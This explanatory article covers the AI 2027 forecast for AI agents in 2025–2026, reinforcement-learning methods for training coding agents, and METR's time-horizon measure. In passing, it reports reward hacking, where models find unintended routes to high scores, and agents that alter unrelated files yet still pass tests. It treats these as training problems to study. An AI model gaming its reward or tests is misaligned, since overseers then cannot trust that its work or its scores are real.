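# Agency training and longer time horizons: the first stage of AI agent progress, 2025–2026

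## The April 2025 forecast and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It might browse a website, edit a spreadsheet, or write and run a program. The few agents on sale in early 2025 made frequent mistakes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a scenario in which agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough in 2027 to take over much of AI research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text for general readers.

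On the day of publication, both men appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Patel asked what they expected of 2025, and Alexander answered that AI companies would "start with agency training, expand the time horizons, get coding going well". Agency training means training a model on whole tasks of many steps, so that it gets better at acting and not only at answering. Alexander expected slightly better coding in 2025, then slightly better agents and coding in 2026. He expected this progress to lead to agents that would begin to help seriously with AI research in 2027. The rest of the scenario, including the arms race, depends on that sequence.

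### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than programming the model's behaviour directly. In pretraining, they run a huge amount of text through the network (roughly one internet's worth, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors put it) and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. It learns, for example, to follow "Pleased to meet" with "you". Predicting that much text well requires a lot of knowledge, so a pretrained model has learned facts, programming languages and the styles of many authors. Companies then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further to respond to instructions.

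In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automatic check or a judge scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. This method needs no text to imitate. It suits tasks with many acceptable solutions, where a developer can recognise success more easily than write out how to achieve it.

Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, executes the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action, until the task ends. The scaffold also supplies memory and standing instructions. In a discussion on the podcast about why language models had made so few discoveries, Alexander suggested that one could build a scaffold to find forgotten links between words.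 It would make a model compare every combination of words it knows, note the similar ones on a scratch pad, and think harder about any type of word that keeps turning up there.

Unlike a scaffold, agency training changes the model's weights, mostly through reinforcement learning in environments, which are software settings with tools, a starting state and a way of scoring the model's work. Kokotajlo's case for it starts from a rule of thumb he gave Patel, which is to ask what a model was trained to do when it cannot do something. Pretraining rewards prediction and gives a model little practice at carrying a piece of work through.

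Eli Lifland, another author, later described this reasoning to Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the group began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought that models were already very good at most things other than "long-horizon agency". The group uses this term for work of many steps that requires breaking a problem down, noticing and correcting mistakes, judging progress, and changing approach if there is none. He reasoned that companies had not yet scaled up this kind of training very much, so a few more factors of ten might be enough. Lifland presents this as Kokotajlo's intuition at the time, and much of the forecast depends on it.

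Patel was doubtful. He said credible people had been announcing since ChatGPT that reinforcement learning on top of a language model would soon produce a working engineer, but every layer of the job had turned out harder than the strongest optimists expected. He asked why the next layer should be easier. Alexander and Kokotajlo replied that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress. Alexander recalled that the expected date for human-level AI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2050 to about 2030 in five years. That is a fair answer to the charge that AI forecasts are always too optimistic, but it leaves open whether training on long tasks would scale as Kokotajlo hoped.

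To measure progress on long tasks, Kokotajlo and his co-authors used a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had introduced the measure weeks before. The forecast used METR's trend for coding tasks, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

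### The scenario from mid-2025 to January 2027

In the forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the public first sees agents in mid-2025. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses, and they check with the user before buying anything. Few people adopt them. They are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and stories of bungled tasks spread on social media. Specialised agents get less publicity but do better. Coding agents work more like employees than assistants, taking instructions through a workplace chat program and making substantial changes to code on their own, sometimes saving hours or days. Research agents spend half an hour searching the internet to answer one question. The best of these products cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies still find a use for them.

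The forecast's section on late 2025 introduces OpenBrain, a fictional company representing whichever American developer is ahead. OpenBrain builds data centres large enough for a training run of 10^28 floating point operations (single additions and multiplications), compared with 2×10^25 for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to beat its rivals by automating its own work. Its new internal model, Agent-1, is good at many things and great at helping with research, partly because code is easy to check automatically. The training environments in which Agent-1 learns to program and browse the web also make it a capable hacker. OpenBrain never quite finishes training Agent-1 because it keeps issuing new versions trained on more data or with a weakness patched.

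By early 2026 OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI help, and releases Agent-1 to the public. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human, knows practically every programming language, and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but it is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, because a manager can usually split a day's work into smaller chunks.

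The forecast's account of mid-2026 is mainly about China, whose government brings its AI researchers together. Late in the year, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much to use. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who know how to manage and check teams of AIs earn very well.

In January 2027 OpenBrain changes its training methods for a new model, Agent-2. It produces large amounts of synthetic data (text that AI models write) and filters it for quality. It also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks, which costs $4 billion a year according to a footnote, based on about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours each. OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 almost continuously by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and updates the weights every day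 with data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best humans at designing and implementing experiments, but its "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff.

### The AI R&D progress multiplier

The 50% figure for early 2026 is a "progress multiplier" of 1.5. The forecast uses this multiplier to link better coding to everything it predicts for 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by comparing two imagined versions of the leading AI project. The first uses AI in its research as normal. The second may not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up its work, and neither may add much computing power. If the second needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

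Algorithmic progress here means better methods for turning computing power into capability. *AI 2027* estimates that it makes up about half of all AI progress, and growth in computing power makes up the other half. A multiplier of M on algorithmic progress therefore makes the overall pace roughly (M + 1)/2 times normal, so M = 1.5 speeds up AI progress as a whole by only about a quarter. *AI 2027* makes a similar calculation for a later point in the story, where a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

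The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so it is much smaller than the gain in coding speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper. They guess that it would make coding about a hundred times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster (four in the scenario's main text), because researchers would still have to wait for results, discuss them and decide what to try next.

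A multiplier is also a relative speed. If the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, at a multiplier of 100 it would halve every 3.65 days. That pace would not last long, because researchers would soon reach the diminishing returns that they would otherwise have reached years later.

Nobody can measure the multiplier directly, because no company runs a version of itself without AI help for comparison. Estimates have to come from surveys of researchers or from experiments on some part of their work.

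### What one can check

The claims below come from *AI 2027* and its footnotes unless another source is cited. They refer to four benchmarks: OSWorld (simple tasks on an ordinary computer), SWE-bench Verified (real problems reported in Python software projects), Cybench (professional hacking-competition tasks), and RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems).

1. By mid-2025 computer-using agents score 65% on OSWorld, up from 38% for Operator, OpenAI's agent of early 2025, and still struggle to find widespread use.
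2. By mid-2025 coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. In a later restatement, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the starting point was 72%.
3. Coding agents make substantial changes on their own and sometimes save hours or days. Agents in general remain unreliable, and many companies use them anyway.
4. By the end of 2025 agents mostly stop making basic mouse-click errors and misreading what is on the screen (Kokotajlo, on the podcast).
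5. At the end of 2025 they still cannot operate a computer on their own for long periods. An agent can more or less organise an office happy hour, but not dependably (Kokotajlo again).
6. In early 2026 the best model scores 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench. The Cybench score matches a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours, and the RE-Bench score matches top experts who have eight hours.
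7. In early 2026 that model is very fast at well-specified coding problems and poor at simple long tasks.
8. The progress multiplier at the leading company is 1.5 in early 2026 and, by the AI Futures Project's restatement, 1.9 at the end of the year.
9. By the end of 2026 the 80% time horizon for coding is about three working weeks. This figure, too, is from the restatement, and describes a central path in the model behind the scenario. The curve that the authors first published was steeper because of an error, which they corrected in December 2025.
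10. In late 2026 the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil.
11. In January 2027 the leading company trains its newest model almost continuously on long and varied tasks, spends billions on human recordings of such tasks, and has a multiplier of 3.

Some of the forecast's items are easier to check than others. A benchmark score is a number with a date, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "unreliable" or "turmoil". Even the benchmark claims are somewhat ambiguous. One footnote puts a skilled non-expert at 70% on OSWorld and another at 80%, so an agent that scored 75% would be above human level by the first figure and below it by the second.

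The figures were bold compared with a survey that asked forecasters about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers as 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 60% on OSWorld, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected about the median score on SWE-bench Verified, and more than the median on OSWorld, by mid-2025. On Cybench, they expected 23 points more than the median within months of the end of 2025.

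### How firmly the authors held it

Because of the title *AI 2027*, many readers have assumed that the authors would have bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode if the probability peaks early and then declines over decades, because less than half of it has accumulated by the peak.

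Alexander had already said this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research done by AIs speeds up further AI research, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, and admitted that the group had kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying. Lifland's medians were 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AI 2027's supplement on dates, *Timelines Forecast*, gives a superhuman coder only a "substantial chance" of arriving by 2027.

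Lifland told Filan that on the large questions the group tried to write down what it thought most likely, then filled in particulars that it knew to be individually improbable. A burrito order is one of those particulars. The benchmark scores have a firmer basis, because for 2025 and 2026 the group relied heavily on extending straight trend lines for computing power, algorithmic improvement and past benchmark results. It considered this part of the forecast much better grounded than what follows. From 2027 the AIs in the story speed up the research that produces their successors, so the group bends the trend lines upward, and it allows that events could run up to about five times slower or faster than written. A missed score in 2025 would therefore be evidence against the extrapolation, but a run of accurate scores would be little evidence about the feedback loop on which the 2027 forecast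 depends.

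## How a model is trained to act over many steps: the methods of 2024 and 2025

Kokotajlo's idea that increasing agency training by a few more factors of ten might be enough had some support by April 2025. Reinforcement learning had just made language models much better at mathematics and competitive programming, where the model works out one answer to a short question. During 2025 researchers applied nearly the same method to tasks that take dozens of actions. The largest companies published little about how they did this, so most of what outsiders can check comes from university groups and smaller companies, which released their code and data. In their best-documented projects, they trained agents to repair software.

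### From short problems to actions

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a detailed account of how to train a comparable model. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pretrained model and skipped the usual step of training it to imitate worked solutions, because the company suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. In each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which were scored by fixed rules. A program compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran a piece of code against test cases, and the model earned a further reward for keeping to the required format.

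R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward rules did not score the reasoning itself, but the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

A model solving a mathematics problem gets no feedback from its environment between question and answer. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a limiting case of acting. In a longer task, the record of an attempt also contains text that the model did not write, such as the output of a command. According to *DeepSWE* (2025), Together AI's report on a coding agent it trained with a group called Agentica, researchers extend the method to agents by excluding that text from the weight update, so that the model learns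 only from the words it wrote.

Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that reinforcement learning had "finally worked" on language models, but that only mathematics and competitive programming had given conclusive proof. Nobody had yet demonstrated agents that worked well for long periods. Patel recalled a remark by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that companies were spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning, while a base model cost hundreds of millions. Douglas answered that companies wanted to get the algorithm right before paying for a large run, and that OpenAI had already used ten times as much computing power for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's premise that there was a lot of room to scale up, but it gives little indication of how much the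 extra computing power would improve performance on long tasks.

### One round of training

Golubev and colleagues, most of them at the company Nebius AI, trained a coding agent on thousands of real software faults. One example comes from DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry. A user reported that after an edit left a dataset with nine rows, the library still gave its size as ten. A programmer fixed the fault by adding one line of code, and a new test shortened a dataset and checked the reported size. The training task consists of the faulty code, the user's report and the test.

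1. The training program picks a batch of tasks, 300 at a time in the first stage of this run.
2. The model attempts each task ten times, each time in a separate copy of the software. It reads the report, searches the files, edits code, runs commands to see what happens, and finally submits its work. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the ten attempts differ. Researchers call the full record of an attempt, with every action and result, a trajectory.
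3. The environment runs the tests on the submitted code. The attempt scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. A score that comes from an automatic check like this one is a verifiable reward.
4. The program compares the ten scores for each task and works out how far each attempt was above or below the average.
5. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely and the actions in the worse ones less likely. The next round starts from the changed model.

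The team ran more than 100 of these rounds. To discourage long attempts, it subtracted a penalty that began after ten steps and grew to a full point at the 40-step limit, so a correct fix that took 25 steps scored 0.5.

### The objective and the group-relative advantage

In mathematical terms the model is a policy, π. It gives the probability π(a | h) of an action a after a history h, which is everything the agent has done and seen so far. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise the expected score R of a whole trajectory τ:

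J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

The algorithm cannot work out directly how a small change in the weights would alter the result of a software test. Policy-gradient methods estimate it from trial and error instead:

∇J(θ) = E[A(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

For each step t, ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make the action aₜ more likely. The advantage, A(τ), measures how much better or worse the attempt went than expected. The update makes every action in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

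Policy-gradient methods differ largely in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will turn out from any given point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on a mathematics model, introduced a simpler method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has no critic. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

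Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every word the model wrote in a successful attempt receives the same +1.73. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success moves the weights more than a common one. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

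Leaving out the critic saves memory, but GRPO usually needs far more attempts per task, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers have since changed many details. Together AI, for example, left out the division by the standard deviation because dividing by it biases how much weight hard and easy tasks receive. But the original formula is still in use, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives it unchanged, with scores of 0 and 1.

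GRPO also limits how far one round can move the model. A round usually includes several weight updates, and after the first of them the model is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

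where "clip" holds the ratio between two bounds. Golubev and colleagues set these at 0.8 and 1.3 in their first stage. Once a token from a good attempt has become 30% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain.

The calculation is valid only if the old model sampled the attempts from its full range of probabilities. The team accidentally broke this condition when it upgraded the software that runs the model, because the new version excluded unlikely tokens by default. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten rounds, and recovered when the team restored the original sampling.

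### Why length makes this hard

Errors compound over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it will complete about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will complete about 90%. An agent with 99% reliability per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, which rises to about 690 steps at 99.9%. Under these assumptions, and if every step takes about the same time, cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the 50% time horizon by about ten.

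Real agents can recover from many mistakes, for example by trying something else when a test fails. In Patel's interview, Douglas and Trenton Bricken, also of Anthropic, disagreed about how much reliability per step matters. Bricken still thought unreliability was the main thing holding agents back. Douglas had thought so a year earlier but had changed his mind. By 2025 he thought agents coped well with difficult problems of narrow scope, but did worse when they lacked context, had to change many files, or had to explore to find out what the task involved. If he is right, agents need practice at exploring unfamiliar problems, as well as to make fewer mistakes.

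The reward is also sparse. An agent may take 50 actions and receive a single score at the end, whereas pretraining corrects the model on every token it predicts. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. With a pass-or-fail score, the model learns nothing from the other groups. At a success rate of 20%, 83% of groups contain at least one success.

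These percentages apply to tasks of equal difficulty, and a realistic mixture is less favourable. Before training, the model that Golubev and colleagues used solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in single attempts. If it had had the same 11.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 70% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 31%, because its successes clustered on the easier tasks.

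Douglas told Patel that a model has to succeed sometimes to learn, and that language models have an advantage here over the game-playing systems of around 2017. Those systems failed for a long time before they learned the basics, while a language model can produce roughly sensible actions from the start. Trainers can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty. For the second stage of their run, Golubev and colleagues removed the tasks the agent solved about two-thirds of the time and those it had never solved, leaving 2,028 of the 7,249 tasks.

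GRPO is crude at credit assignment, the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit or blame. It applies one advantage to thousands of tokens, so when a sound diagnosis is followed by a clumsy edit that fails, both are penalized. Useless steps can also be rewarded. Together AI describes agents that could fix a fault within ten steps, then alter unrelated files and still pass the tests, so training reinforced the pointless edits too. Averaging over many rounds separates useful actions from useless ones, but longer attempts need more averaging.

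Golubev and colleagues list possible remedies: partial credit for passing some of the tests, a critic that judges each step, or several attempts that share the same early steps, so that differences in score must come from the later ones. *DeepSeekMath* reported better results in mathematics when a second model scored each step of the reasoning rather than only the outcome. DeepSeek later avoided using trained models as judges for *DeepSeek-R1*'s reasoning tasks, because large-scale training encouraged reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended route to a high score.

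Trainers also have to decide what to do with attempts that hit a limit on time, text or steps. Together AI excluded them from the weight update and found that this helped prevent the agent's performance from collapsing during training. Golubev and colleagues warn against excluding them because, in their run, such attempts often came from an agent repeating itself in a loop, and an agent that is never penalized for looping may do it more. The two teams used different models and scoring rules, so their results do not show which approach is better.

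Long attempts also take a lot of computing power. Each one needs its own running copy of the software, and the model must process a growing history at every step. Golubev and colleagues used 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and every round lasted as long as its slowest attempt. Together AI ran 512 software environments at once, for eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. With other experiments, the total reached thousands of environments, which crashed the program that managed them. The company also cut the time limit for tests from the benchmark's 30 minutes to five.

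### How researchers build coding environments

A coding environment needs a version of a project that contains a fault, a description of the fault, tests that detect it, and an installation in which the code runs. The installation was the main obstacle in 2024. SWE-bench offered about 19,000 training tasks with human fixes but no installations, so nobody could automatically score an agent's work on them.

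For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each candidate paired a user's report with the change that resolved it. The team then concentrated on 11 projects, configured the supporting software for each task by hand, and kept a task only if the human fix made more tests pass. The work took about 200 hours and yielded 2,438 tasks, which filled six terabytes.

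*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order by starting with working projects and then adding bugs to them. An agent installed each project and ran its tests, and a person spent about seven minutes per project checking the installation steps. To create the bugs, the team had language models rewrite functions or undo old improvements, used a program to delete conditions and loops, and combined several bugs into one task. About half of the changes broke at least one test. The team kept those and had a language model write a user's bug report for each. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. Tasks from the same project shared one installation, so the collection took up only 295 gigabytes.

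In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built tasks from recorded changes to projects' code. Most of these changes had no user's report, so a language model wrote the description of the fault from tests that failed before the change and passed after it. Where a change lacked tests, the team generated them. The collection has 8,135 tasks, 4,578 of them from projects that do not appear in SWE-bench.

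Artificial descriptions seem to be nearly as useful as real ones. An agent that Jain and colleagues trained on tasks with human-written reports scored 28.0%, and one trained on tasks with generated reports scored 27.8%. The evidence on artificial faults is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues found that faults made by asking a model to insert a bug were much less useful for training than faults made by undoing real improvements. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) later compared SWE-smith with SWE-Gym and found SWE-smith slightly less useful, despite its far greater size. Neither collection helped Together AI much in reinforcement learning, because the agent often failed every attempt in a group. R2E-Gym offered a better progression from easy to hard tasks.

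The tests also need checking, because a faulty test penalises correct work. Golubev and colleagues started with the 21,336 tasks in SWE-rebench and discarded about two-thirds. They ran the tests 50 times to find those with inconsistent results, and removed tasks in which the agent would have had to guess a function's name. They also left out tasks whose fixes touched more than seven files or 500 lines, so the agent practised only on repairs of moderate size.

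### What imitation and reinforcement learning achieved

Before reinforcement learning became common for coding agents, researchers mostly trained them by imitation. Public code repositories record a programmer's finished fix but not the steps that led to it, so there were few human examples of those steps to copy. Open research projects instead ran a stronger commercial model on many tasks, kept the successful trajectories, and trained a smaller model to reproduce them.

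The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved in a single attempt, before and after training. The teams used different scaffolds and step limits, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Training run | Base model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation of 491 successes by GPT-4o and Claude | 7.0% | 20.6% |
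| Jain and colleagues, April 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation of 3,321 successes by Claude | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, April 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation of 5,016 successes by Claude | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Together AI, July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks | 23% | 42.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues, August 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Imitation of its own successes, then reinforcement learning on 7,249 tasks | 11.4% | 39.0% |

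Imitation brings quick gains because the model is given a good action at every step and doesn't have to find one by trial and error. After training on only 491 examples, Pan and colleagues' agent got stuck repeating the same action in 24% of tasks, down from 29%. Copying the teacher's written reasoning also helps. Jain and colleagues' agent scored 34.4% when it learned from both reasoning and actions, and 30.4% when it learned from actions alone. However, imitation requires a better model to copy, and its returns diminish. A smaller model in the same project improved little after about 800 examples.

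A model can also imitate its own successes, with mixed results. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their agent's own successful trajectories to the training data, its score on an easier version of the benchmark fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. Golubev and colleagues raised their model's score from 11.4% to 20.5% by training it on 6,548 of its own successful trajectories. The base model often failed because it wrote commands that the scaffold could not read, and the team left these badly formatted steps out of the update. The training made successes common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

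Reinforcement learning then raised the score from 20.5% to 39.0%. Together AI's DeepSWE agent gained a similar amount, about 19 points, from reinforcement learning alone. (Its widely quoted score of 59% is for a system that picks the best of 16 attempts.) The company noticed that the agent had begun to test unusual inputs and to run a project's existing tests before submitting, although it was not explicitly rewarded for either habit. The company had also tried starting from imitation, but models first trained on Claude's trajectories showed no improvement after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

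Another agent trained by reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-weight SkyRL-Agent, improved only from 18.0% to 21.6% in a comparison by Golubev and colleagues. The better open agents still trailed commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 58.2% in tests that Yang and colleagues cite. Open models soon passed that level, and the agent in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reached 64.0% in February 2026.

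Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more consistently. *DeepSeekMath* found evidence for the second view. Training made the model's most frequent answer correct more often, but did not increase the number of problems it could solve at least once in many tries. Patel asked Douglas about a similar result from Tsinghua University. Douglas replied that such experiments had probably used little computing power compared with pretraining, and pointed out that reinforcement learning had taught systems to play Go and chess better than humans.

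The results of Golubev and colleagues give some support to Douglas. During the first stage of reinforcement learning, the share of tasks that their agent solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% to 54.6%, so the agent was now solving some tasks that it had failed in all ten earlier attempts. But the earlier model might have solved many of these tasks if it had been given a hundred attempts.

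Of these experiments, the second stage of that run comes closest to testing Kokotajlo's idea about length. The team doubled the maximum number of steps from 40 to 80 and the amount of text the agent could handle from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but scores on two sets of newer tasks barely changed, from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%. Together AI likewise gained two points at most by allowing its agent more than 32,000 tokens. Most of these repairs probably do not need so many steps or tokens. If so, training for longer work requires longer tasks as well as higher limits.

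## March 2025: measuring agents by the length of task they complete

A score on SWE-bench Verified gives little idea of how an agent would do on longer work, and it becomes uninformative once the best agents complete nearly all of the repairs. On 19 March 2025, two weeks before *AI 2027* appeared, METR proposed the time horizon as an alternative. In its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that the best models beat experts on most exam-style problems yet could not carry out substantial projects alone. It attributed this to agents having more trouble with long sequences of steps than with single steps, so it chose to measure them by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full.

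### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite has about 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data to another format, then write the program |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing what it does |

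HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. GPT-3 had failed every HCAST task, so HCAST alone could not distinguish the models of 2019 and 2020. METR therefore wrote the short SWAA tasks, before seeing how any model did on them. Every task in the suite can be done by typing commands, and a program scores the result.

METR hired professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to find out how long the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks take. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR employees timed the SWAA tasks with a special web application, because the ordinary set-up adds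 several seconds of overhead, which is too much for a two-second task.

The team timed people on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but only 286 of 558 at the others. The team defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, whereas the ordinary mean would give two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' performance better. They had no usable timings for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated those lengths. In RE-Bench everyone had eight hours to do as well as possible, so the team set the length at eight hours and used the average human score as the pass mark.

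### Running and scoring the agents

METR tested 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 that were at the frontier when they came out, and four that were slightly behind it. Each model made about eight attempts at each task. Most used the same simple scaffold, which let the model run Python code and system commands and kept the history within the length the model could read. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1 struggled to use tools in this scaffold, so METR gave them different ones. In o1's scaffold, the model proposed six possible actions and rated them, and the scaffold carried out the highest rated. GPT-2 could not read enough text to work in any scaffold. METR gave it zero on all the longer tasks because the much stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero.

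Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent must reach the target set for the human baseliners to succeed. This makes the test strict on long tasks, because an agent that completes most of an eight-hour problem usually gets no credit.

The models' average success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. The logarithm of the time a person takes to do a task accounted for 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. According to METR, the models of March 2025 completed almost all tasks that take a person less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

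### From success rates to a time horizon

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, and the fitting program chooses h and β so that the curve matches the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of n similar tasks counts for 1/√n, so that these families don't dominate the result. A family of 16 crossword puzzles, for example, has the weight of four separate tasks.

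The method is a variant of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, rather than inferring it from the answers, and so can express ability in minutes and hours.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

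p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Its time horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

1. At 80% success the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. So (289/27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585.
2. For a one-hour task, the odds are (289/60)^0.585 ≈ 2.5.
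3. Odds of 2.5 to 1 correspond to a success rate of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%.

The same curve gives about 43% for an eight-hour task. Doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by only a third. When an agent's curve is steeper, its 50% and 80% horizons are closer together. In the first version of the paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025. Those figures imply a β of about 1, so the odds halve each time the length doubles. With that slope, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 72 minutes instead of 27.

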